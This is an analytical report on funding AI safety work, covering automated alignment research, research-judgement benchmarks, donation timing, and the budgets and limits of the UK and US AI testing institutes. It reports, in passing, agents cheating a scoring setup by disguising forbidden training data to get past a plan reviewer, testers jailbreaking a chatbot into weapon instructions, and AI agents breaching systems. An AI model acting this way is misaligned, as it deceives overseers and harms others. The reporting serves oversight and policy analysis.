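AI agents can already do some safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and submit it to a separate program that scored it on three to five benchmarks. The rules forbade copying a stronger model's behaviour and disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

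For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times the original size. For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours each designing a method. The researchers worked on seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference. So agents may not need a senior researcher to tell them where to look on problems like these, and the field's biggest shortage is of senior researchers.

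The contest was unfair to the researchers, who submitted one design without seeing its results, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts. A donor may not care, since 150 attempts are cheap. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five of them working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips used for training.

That price counts against the claim that AI labour could absorb tens of billions of dollars. At $4 an hour, $1 billion would keep 28,500 agents working day and night for a year, and this kind of work would run out of good benchmarks long before the money was spent. Harder faults would cost more. Chen and colleagues point out that some may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so every test of a fix needs many long runs.

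They also tried something closer to what AI companies would want, using a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to train an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. An outside donor could not have paid for this experiment without Anthropic's permission, however much compute the donor had.

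*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a narrower skill, how well a model chooses its next experiment. Its eight tasks come from AI research in general and include some alignment work. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent carries it out on a single chip, with a budget of 40 chip-hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two on each task, and the best human attempt set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (plausible range 1.15 to 4.4), meaning it reached comparable scores with less than half the computing time. The model's average run cost $282 and an expert's cost $9,123, so $1 million buys about 3,500 runs by the model or 110 by experts.

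The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much compute they used, has doubled only about every 15 months. The slower figure is more relevant to a donor who cares mainly about the quality of the results.

Paying a model to think longer seems to help a little. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think much more between experiments, its cost rose by 53% and its efficiency by 38%, though the gain could be due to chance. At the recent pace of progress, a donor could get the same improvement by waiting six weeks for a better model.

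Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are quick to score. When they withheld the scoring rule on four of them, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the second figure probably makes the model look worse than it is, because the experts had worked with the scoring rule. Still, one would expect such a drop if agents depend on a clear score. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions.

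### Research that somebody has to judge

Many questions in safety research can't be settled by running a benchmark, such as whether a theory of deception is right or whether a safeguard will hold against a system that doesn't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can at least tell a promising safety proposal from a poor one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

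The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other researchers' ratings agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. The blogger Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that, without a certain shortcut, scores on the test have been declining over time, with OpenAI's models falling below chance. He suggested that the models may have a different research philosophy, which would explain scores lower than guessing would produce. The models could even be right where they disagree with the experts, but the test can't show this because it measures only agreement with the experts' opinions.

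That standard is also somewhat unreliable. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. A reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that both the researchers and the models had been given too little time. Each model's score is also uncertain by about ten percentage points because there were only 92 pairs.

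So the evidence that models judge research badly is weaker than the evidence that they do measurable research well. But a donor who wants to spend billions on AI labour still needs a source of good judgement. At $282 a run, $1 billion buys about 3.5 million projects of the size that Jaffe and Sherburn used. Checking each for one hour would occupy nearly 2,000 researchers for a year, in a field of a few thousand. Nobody would check them all, but choosing which ones to check takes the same judgement that Baig and colleagues were testing. In the earlier two-input model, AI labour substitutes for people where a benchmark can be used to score the result, and complements them where a person has to assess it.

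Checking also has to catch cheating. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents tried, or 2.4%. Usually an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but a few agents disguised forbidden training data to get it past the program that reviewed their plans. None of the cheating produced a winning method, but the rules were explicit and the agents weren't trying very hard to escape detection. A model's general ability may also be a poor guide to its usefulness for safety research, since Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on such tasks.

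Honest mistakes may be harder to deal with. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) focus on research that looks convincing but contains a systematic error that neither people nor other AI systems notice, rather than on sabotage or obvious failure. Developers would then train the next model in the false belief that they knew how to make it safe. Buying more copies of the same agent doesn't reduce this danger, because they are all likely to miss the same error.

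Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that score well, and people refine the best ones. Building a good benchmark means turning a vague worry into something a program can measure, and each new one lets cheap AI labour work on another problem. Donors can pay for benchmark-building today. One *TASTE* author expects models to get much better at easily checked research anyway, but doesn't know how much that will improve their work on research that is harder to check.

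### Whether to give now or wait

If AI labour will be much better and cheaper in a few years, a donor might do more good by investing the money until then. The philosopher Will MacAskill makes this case in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast conversation with Tom Davidson. He thinks a donor who takes very powerful AI seriously should expect investments to grow 10- to 100-fold, because markets don't seem to have priced it in. He also argues that AI workers would let organisations expand without hiring, and that donors who adapted quickly could find bargains that slower institutions missed. According to Manifund, which saw a draft of the argument, MacAskill estimates that a large donor might want to give away about 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the share should be 30% to 50%.

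MacAskill sees good opportunities now, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars' worth a year. He thinks the best are often grants that will let donors give more, and more effectively, later. Manifund replies that ordinary grants mostly do this anyway, because an organisation founded today has several years to find out what works and earn trust, and its funders get several years of practice.

The larger disagreement is about other donors. Manifund points out that the people who will give away AI fortunes already hold AI shares, so their wealth will grow too. Suppose a gift of $1 billion would be half of this year's giving. If the donor waits until it grows to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that Manifund expects from the new donors will have grown to $1 trillion, and the gift will be 1% of the total. If a donor's impact depends on their share of all giving, waiting will have reduced it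 by a factor of 50.

This is equivalent to assuming that doubling the budget halves the value of the next dollar. If a donor's money grows g-fold while everyone's yearly giving grows G-fold, the donor does g/G times as much good by waiting as by giving now, unless better AI labour means each dollar buys more research. To break even, a dollar has to buy G/g times as much research as it does now.

| Assumption | Donor's money grows | Yearly giving grows | How many times as far money must go |
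|---|---|---|---|
| Savings double each year and giving grows 1.6-fold, for three years | 8-fold | 4-fold | 0.5 |
| AI fortunes add $6 billion a year to safety, and everyone's money grows tenfold | 10-fold | 48-fold | 5 |
| Manifund's example | 10-fold | 500-fold | 50 |
| Manifund's example, but this donor's money grows 100-fold | 100-fold | 500-fold | 5 |

The first row uses the growth rates from the July estimate, under which saving beats spending now even if AI labour never improves. The commentator behind those rates still values a dollar given now above a dollar saved, and thinks the field is spending too little. Manifund's $100 billion a year looks much too high for AI safety alone, since the current value of the AI fortunes implies less than $60 billion a year for all causes, even at a 10% payout. The second row assumes that a tenth of that goes to safety. For saving to be better in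 that case, a dollar would have to buy about five times as much research as it does now, which is easy to imagine for research that a benchmark can score and much harder to imagine for research that people have to judge.

The last row shows that, under Manifund's assumptions, high returns would justify waiting only if the donor did ten times better than other people who own AI shares. The July commentator thought something like this was possible, forecasting that AI companies would go from 4% of the world's wealth to 60%. That would multiply an average AI investor's share of world wealth by 15, and shrewd choices and borrowed money could raise the multiple to 400, though the commentator called the higher figure unstable. Critics replied that borrowing can wipe out an investor whose forecast is only slightly wrong, and that strategies that work for a small fund may not work for hundreds of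 billions of dollars.

Everything in the table also depends on a donor's money becoming less useful as other people give more. If AI labour could absorb almost any amount of money at nearly constant returns, other people's giving would barely have this effect, and MacAskill's case would be much stronger. The evidence so far supports nearly constant returns only for measurable problems, and only while the supply of benchmarks lasts. It seems reasonable to save for compute, which gets cheaper and more useful by the month, and to spend now on benchmarks and on the people who will judge the results, because training them takes years.

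MacAskill has a related worry that giving well on a large scale may depend on real-world lessons that have to be learned one after another, however much AI labour is available. Some projects are slow in the same way, and a reader of Manifund's reply gave the example of growing crops under simulated nuclear winter. Donors' values can also change over a long wait, so Forethought discusses irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation bound by a written constitution. MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

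Mowshowitz, quoted by another reader of Manifund's reply, called MacAskill's position "bonkers". In his view, money saved for the intelligence explosion arrives too late, when people have either already lost control or are succeeding and have plenty of funding. Manifund similarly thinks that giving AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment comes close to letting them take over, and would rather spend while people still have some influence. MacAskill denies that the arrival of very capable AI is a deadline for spending. They may also disagree partly because they have different goals. MacAskill thinks some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, and a donor who cares most about improving those futures has more use for money late in the process than one who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe.

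The wait may be short. Savings that double every year take more than three years to grow tenfold and almost seven to grow a hundredfold. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #193* that Anthropic, in the amended filing for its stock market listing, warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. If an intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards, most of the growth MacAskill expects would have to come during the explosion itself, and donors would have very little time to find out whether anyone will sell them the compute.

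## Technical staff and testing capacity inside government

Governments can act on the results of safety tests in ways that charities and universities can't. They can warn hospitals and power companies about a new kind of attack, change the law or restrict the sale of a model. But officials without their own technical staff have to rely on what the model's developer tells them.

People most often compare two government testing centres, AISI in London and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. The two centres together spend about $95 million a year, roughly 6% of what philanthropists are giving to AI safety in 2026.

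### What a testing centre needs

Testing requires people who are good at making a model misbehave. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at AISI asking a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. The chatbot refused until they sent it thousands of automated prompts, and then it gave them instructions. AISI tells developers about such weaknesses, and the developers try to fix them and report back.

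Testers also need computers they can seal off. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its latest hacking test with the internet disconnected, a sensible precaution with a model that may be able to break into other people's systems. Staff need vetting too. AISI's job advertisement, *Expression of Interest*, requires a criminal record check and basic security clearance, and strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorism check.

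Government testers want access to models before release, often with the safeguards off, so they can measure what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. Developers in both countries provide this access voluntarily.

The last requirement is a close link with the security agencies, which know more than any university about real attackers and can receive findings too dangerous to publish. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in spring 2026, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

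Private nonprofits can supply much of this capacity, and several do. But AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* points out that a company that invites a private evaluator can limit what the evaluator sees or end the arrangement. A company can do the same to a government centre with no legal powers, though it may hesitate to offend a government.

### What Britain's money has bought

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its spending plans, DSIT (2025) allocated AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, which DSIT described as enough to maintain current operations.

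With that money, AISI has built a technical staff of more than 100 and tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). It has access agreements with the main developers and gives away Inspect, its software for running tests. It also funds outside researchers, including through the Alignment Project.

Some of this work has probably made models harder to misuse. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules, but several hours for a model from the next generation, about 40 times as long. AISI had been reporting weaknesses to the developers, so it may have contributed to the improvement. The developers also have safety teams, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed. AISI could still get past the safeguards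 of every system it tested.

According to the same DSIT release, AI helps non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not have done. The Massachusetts laboratory trial found no clear benefit for beginners attempting the whole procedure, so a government centre's findings need checking too.

Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) also show officials how fast the danger is growing. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI then needed a harder test to measure stronger models.

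That test was a simulated company network with much better defences and no deliberately planted way to break in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In results AISI published in December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated fault cut another short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

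Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists large caveats to the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, said the test didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

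Even so, the NCSC called the result a significant step up and advised British organisations to treat any cyber-risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to disconnect old systems. It had helped to review the simulated network's design, so it knew what the test measured. A university could have built the same network (AISI used an American security company, SpecterOps), but a university's warning would carry less weight with a bank or a hospital. The number of organisations that followed the advice will matter more than the test score, but it is far too early to know how many did.

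A typical successful run of the test by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so all 12 runs cost roughly $2,000. The expensive part was the five months of expert work on the test, which the best models passed at the first attempt. If models keep improving this quickly, AISI will have to build harder tests more often to know as much as it does now. A flat budget would then buy less useful information each year.

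HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an additional £120 million for AISI in the October 2026 Budget. It gives a three-year period for another institute's £23 million but no period for AISI's money. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by techUK, a trade body that had asked for the increase, does not give one either. If the £120 million covers the three financial years from April 2027, AISI's yearly budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million. If AISI has to spend it all in one year, its budget will triple and then fall back.

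The same Budget funds three bodies that will need some of the people AISI wants to hire. It provides £100 million for a laboratory on AI and biological threats and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in national infrastructure. Another £40 million will pay for a unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

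### How much smaller CAISI is

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI is also receiving a $10 million loan over two years from a federal technology fund. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts half of the loan and puts this year's total at about $15 million.

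The loan explains much of the disagreement between published comparisons. Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much funding as CAISI, while AP puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Neither outlet shows its calculations, but both claims fit an exchange rate of roughly $1.33 to the pound, the rate implied by The New York Times' figures. At that rate, AISI's £66 million for 2025/26 is $88 million, or 5.9 times $15 million, and its £60 million for 2026/27 is $80 million, or eight times $10 million. The New York Times also mentions £360 million of government backing for AISI, which must cover several years.

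AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI and, on Transformer's figures, about twice as much money per person. Some of that money goes to outside researchers.

Several proposals would narrow the gap. Some would only authorise spending, so Congress would set a limit but would still have to approve the money in a separate vote.

| CAISI's yearly funding | Amount | Status | AISI's £60 million is... |
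|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | $10M | Current | 8 times as much |
| Regular budget plus half the loan | $15M | Current | 5.3 times |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20M | Approved by the House science committee | 4 times |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $28M | Sent to Congress | 2.9 times |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100M | Not introduced when Transformer described it | 0.8 times |

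The $28 million figure comes from *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). NIST is the standards institute that houses CAISI, and the increase in the request is relative to a base of $11 million. The same request cuts total funding for NIST's laboratories from $844 million to $729 million. The administration was therefore willing to expand CAISI while cutting most of the work around it. In early November 2026, AP still reported CAISI's yearly allocation as $10 million.

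Transformer and FedScoop give different reasons, which may both be true, for why the House committee stopped at $20 million. Transformer cites a procedural rule that keeps bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. FedScoop reports that Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

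### Whether money is what CAISI lacks

Officials say more funding would at least partly help CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte's committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Obernolte thinks it will eventually need close to $100 million a year, and the committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported his amendment. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, though a company may well prefer a larger advisory body to a regulator.

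CAISI could probably use the smaller increases quickly. Suppose each additional person costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the figure used earlier for safety researchers. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $28 million would then pay for about 43 more people. If CAISI has about 30 staff now, as Transformer's comparison with AISI suggests, that would more than double its staff. Raising the budget to $100 million would pay for about 280 more people, nearly three times the number of technical staff that AISI recruited in its first two and a half years. CAISI would have to spend much of a sum that large on computing power and contractors, or leave it unspent.

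The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, also part of Britain's DSIT, builds AI tools for civil servants. It spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025, according to Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), which cites the Financial Times. DSIT attributed the underspend mainly to "delays in recruitment". The team had 46 employees at the beginning of June, although a minister had promised 70 sixteen months earlier.

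DSIT denied having trouble hiring and said that finding the best people takes time. Recent vacancies had reportedly attracted nearly 250 applications, so slow procedures may have mattered more than a lack of candidates. The incubator paid £67,300 on average, not much above the bottom of AISI's usual range. AISI hired more than 100 technical people inside the same department, so government teams can grow, but the incubator's trouble shows that a team's budget can increase well before it hires the people it needs.

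Pay is an obstacle at AISI too. Most of its offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a pension contribution. At the top of that range, nearly half the salary is a special allowance for technical staff. AI companies offer far more. The New York Times reported that many AISI employees turned down packages worth millions of dollars to do what some of them call a "tour of duty". Kratsios used the same phrase for the postings he wants at CAISI, and said that recruiting experts from better-paid private work takes money.

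AISI, though, could afford higher salaries within its current budget. Paying 200 people £145,000 each would cost £29 million before pensions, less than half of its yearly £60 million. Giving the 50 most valuable researchers an extra £100,000 each would cost £5 million, or about 8% of the budget. AISI would presumably need ministers to accept paying some researchers far more than most senior officials. Without that permission, a larger budget would pay for more people at present salaries but wouldn't help much to recruit or keep the few who could earn millions elsewhere.

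Money can't prevent every departure. Geoffrey Irving left AISI to lead Resolution. Jade Leung, who helped set up AISI, stepped back as its chief technology officer and as the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to personal circumstances. Leung still advises AISI as vice-chair, and the institute now has a chief executive, Henry de Zoete.

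### What happened to CAISI in 2026

CAISI's leadership problems were political. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

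CAISI also lost much of its ability to communicate publicly. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In November AP reported, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that political staff will now soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies, while others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

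Transformer concludes that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have tested the model involved only days earlier, and its head was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. The decision came out of a struggle among cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders. CAISI had access to the model and technical staff, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, but no one was obliged to consider its findings.

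Ten times the budget would not have changed that by itself. CAISI's public output fell this year even though the loan raised its funding by half. Its private work may have improved, but outsiders can no longer tell. Secrecy could also explain why developers credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none in their published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's primary funder is Coefficient Giving, which has an interest in stronger AI oversight, but AP independently reports the change of directors and the end of publication.

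Comparing CAISI with Britain's AISI can't separate the effects of money from those of political support, because a government that values a testing centre tends to give it both. AISI had the prime minister's backing from the start. CAISI's low budget may be a result of its weak position as much as a cause of it.

### What needs a change in the law

AISI has no power to make a company fix a problem, delay a release or hand over a model. Its researchers aren't told how developers train the leading models, so they can measure what a model does but may not find out why. In October 2026 the British government said AISI was testing the newest models "following work with" developers and the American government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). That wording suggests AISI had to negotiate for access, and an extra £120 million doesn't oblige anyone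 to grant access again.

Ministers have so far preferred to leave AISI without statutory powers. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that when a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get them, the minister answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems where people use them. The case for this is that developers may show more to a tester who can't punish them, and that AISI's reports have improved safeguards without any threat of a fine. But the arrangement depends on companies still finding cooperation worthwhile, and they may not when a test result would delay an important product.

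The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, allows the European Commission from August 2026 to demand information from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies that break the rules. The Commission's AI Office does this work. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, but that number includes lawyers, economists and administrators and covers much more than testing, so it isn't directly comparable with AISI's 100 technical staff. Even with these legal powers, the office needs experts to inspect the models, and the Commission has to compete with other employers to recruit them.

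Two of the American proposals deal with authority as well as money. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI and its duties into law, making it harder for an administration to abolish it quietly, and would order a study of whether it should leave NIST and have more powers. The draft Great American AI Act goes further and would have CAISI license private auditors. Leading developers would need to have a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Neither change would cost much compared with the $85 million a year needed to raise CAISI's present budget to Obernolte's target.

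Legal protection might also help with hiring. Transformer notes that a more stable CAISI could attract more talent, which seems plausible. In 2026, a researcher who gave up an AI company's salary for two years in government would also have had to accept that the director might be gone within a week and that the government might never publish the results.

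## How private money reaches government and policy

Donors can't simply add to CAISI's budget. A federal agency generally needs legal permission to spend money Congress didn't give it, and a criminal statute bars outsiders from supplementing a federal employee's salary. Donors who want the government to know more about AI therefore pay for experts to work in government, support organisations that officials can consult, or lobby Congress to spend more.

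### Lending experts to government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places specialists in AI and biotechnology in congressional offices, federal agencies and Washington think tanks, and funds them for one or two years. According to a notice at Rutgers University, fellows earn between $78,000 and more than $190,000, and past hosts include the White House and the Department of Commerce. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* puts the standard salary at $113,000, plus up to $21,000 for health care, training and moving. Horizon has 35 fellows in 2026, compared with about 30 people in all of CAISI. At $134,000 each, the fellows cost about $4.7 million a year, not counting Horizon's own staff.

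Horizon reports a placement rate of 100% in a job advertisement reposted on MisuJob, and in another, on Rise, it reports that more than 90% of alumni have moved into full-time roles. So offices want the fellows, but some of them would have reached Washington without help. Tracking the careers of applicants whom Horizon narrowly rejected would show roughly how many.

Horizon says its biggest obstacle to growth is its own staff capacity. Its cohorts have more than doubled in size since it began and every fellow still finds a host, so demand from government doesn't seem to be the limit yet. A fellowship ten times as large would cost about $47 million a year in pay and benefits, or 3% of what philanthropists are giving to AI safety in 2026, but Horizon would have to select, train and place 350 people.

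Experts on secondment to government keep their jobs elsewhere, which removes some of the risk of joining an unstable agency. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow someone from a university or an eligible nonprofit for up to two years, and sometimes for two more. The two employers agree on who pays. If the home employer covers everything, lending a senior researcher who costs $300,000 a year comes to $600,000 over two years. The secondment also takes a scarce senior person away from research for that time.

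### A foundation for the standards institute

Congress has chartered private foundations that raise money from donors to support the work of some agencies, including the National Institutes of Health. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate* proposes one for NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to provide NIST with expertise and more flexible funding.

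Two Democrats and two Republicans sponsored a bill for such a foundation in the U.S. Senate. Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored the bill to put CAISI into law, introduced a version in the U.S. House (2025). The Institute for Progress supports the idea but warns Congress about conflicts of interest with donors and needless delays in getting started. Conflicts of interest are a serious problem for AI because the richest likely donors own shares in the companies whose models CAISI tests. Banning gifts from those companies would still let their shareholders donate, but extending the ban to shareholders would exclude much of the new money.

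### Testers that governments can draw on

A donor can also pay for testing outside government. Published testing methods and results are a public good, which anyone can use without leaving less for others. Customers tend to underpay for public goods because they can benefit without paying.

Alexander Berger argued in an interview (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*) that philanthropy should build this expertise before governments are ready to regulate. He said that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that the people philanthropists pay now are "the kinds of people who could then get hired by the regulators".

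Berger was answering a question about Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million eight months earlier. Berger said this kind of infrastructure clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. The case is good evidence that a donor can have experts ready before anyone knows what they will be needed for. But OpenAI chose the investigators, and a regulator with legal powers could have sent its own.

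There is less evidence for the second half of Berger's argument, that regulators will later hire these people. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, before becoming head of AI safety at the American testing centre. But Geoffrey Irving left AISI for Resolution, which Coefficient funds. Philanthropy can draw staff out of government as well as supply them, and if regulators still pay far less than nonprofits do, more people may leave government for nonprofits than the reverse. Donors could reduce the problem by asking grantees to lend staff to government.

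### Research institutes and the limits on charities

Policy research institutes turn a general worry into something a legislator can use, such as a draft bill, a cost estimate or a list of objections. The proposal for a NIST foundation is typical of their work. The Institute for Progress spends about as much each year as CAISI's regular budget, but it works on many subjects besides AI. A donor can seldom tell what an institute achieved, because many people contribute to a successful bill and the institute's staff may have written only a few lines of it.

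Most of these institutes are 501(c)(3) charities under US tax law, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the charities must stay out of elections and can lobby only a little. Under the test that many of them choose, a charity can spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying and a falling share after that, up to $1 million a year. Nonpartisan research doesn't count as lobbying, even when it reaches a conclusion about a bill.

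Groups under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit and do some election work, provided it isn't their main activity. They don't have to name their donors publicly, and donations to them aren't tax-deductible. Super PACs exist to influence elections and can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. They must name their donors, but a donor can be a 501(c)(4) group that doesn't name its own donors.

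The charitable deduction is now worth up to 35% for the highest earners, so a $1 million gift to a charity costs them about $650,000. The same $650,000 would buy only $650,000 of lobbying, so the lobbying would have to do 1.54 times as much good per dollar to be the better gift. If an employer would have matched the charitable gift one for one, the figure rises to 3.1.

### Lobbying for another $90 million a year

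In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including universities, think tanks and software companies, wrote to the leaders of the House appropriations committee to ask for more money for NIST and its AI work, including CAISI. Reaching Obernolte's target for CAISI would take about an additional $90 million a year.

Suppose a donor is choosing between a campaign for that increase and an ordinary safety grant that costs the same. Let C be the cost in millions of dollars, p the amount by which the campaign raises the probability of success, and T the number of years the increase lasts. Let v be the value of a dollar at CAISI compared with a dollar of the ordinary grant. The campaign is better if

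p × 90 × T × v > C

If the increase lasts one year and CAISI spends the money as well as the grantee would, a $10 million campaign needs to add 10/90, or 11 percentage points, to the chance of success. A $90 million campaign would need to raise that chance from 0% to 100%. The next table also covers the case where CAISI does only a quarter as much good with each dollar, which is possible because it would struggle to hire enough people.

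| Cost of campaign | One year, spent as well | One year, a quarter as well | Three years, spent as well | Three years, a quarter as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5M | 6 points | 22 | 2 | 7 |
| $10M | 11 | 44 | 4 | 15 |
| $20M | 22 | 89 | 7 | 30 |

Ten million dollars would be a huge amount to spend lobbying for one budget line. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. With the third-quarter filings reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), the nine-month totals for lobbying on all federal issues were $5.6 million for Anthropic, $3.8 million for OpenAI and $6 million for NVIDIA, which uses a different accounting method.

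The first efforts are also the cheapest. If the staff time behind the April letter cost $50,000, the letter needed to raise the chance of winning one year's increase by only about 0.05 percentage points to break even. Lobbying has diminishing returns, so a tenth letter would probably add much less than the first.

But p is only the probability that the campaign adds. Obernolte already wants the money, so Congress might approve it without the campaign. His amendment lacked a clear account of CAISI's needs, which a research institute could supply better than a lobbyist by writing a detailed staffing plan. Congress might also grant only part of the sum. If a $10 million campaign wins only the $28 million budget the president requested, the gain is $18 million, and the campaign must raise the probability of approval by 56 percentage points to pay for itself in one year.

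The formula treats public money as free, as a donor might. If Congress takes the $90 million from NIST's other laboratories, the country loses the work they would have done with it. A donor who cares about that work should subtract its value from v.

Going by the table, a $5 million campaign seems a good bet if the donor expects any increase to last and thinks CAISI can use it. The case for $20 million is much weaker unless somebody first enables CAISI to hire.

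### Whether advocacy is the most underfunded use

Some donors go further and argue that advocacy in general should come before research. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* makes a version of this case, arguing that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research on AI's risks to humanity's survival. Supporters of this view add that research money can come from foundations, donor-advised funds and employers' matching schemes, all of which have trouble paying for lobbying. Individuals face no such restriction, so a person who gives to a research charity is doing something that many institutions could do instead.

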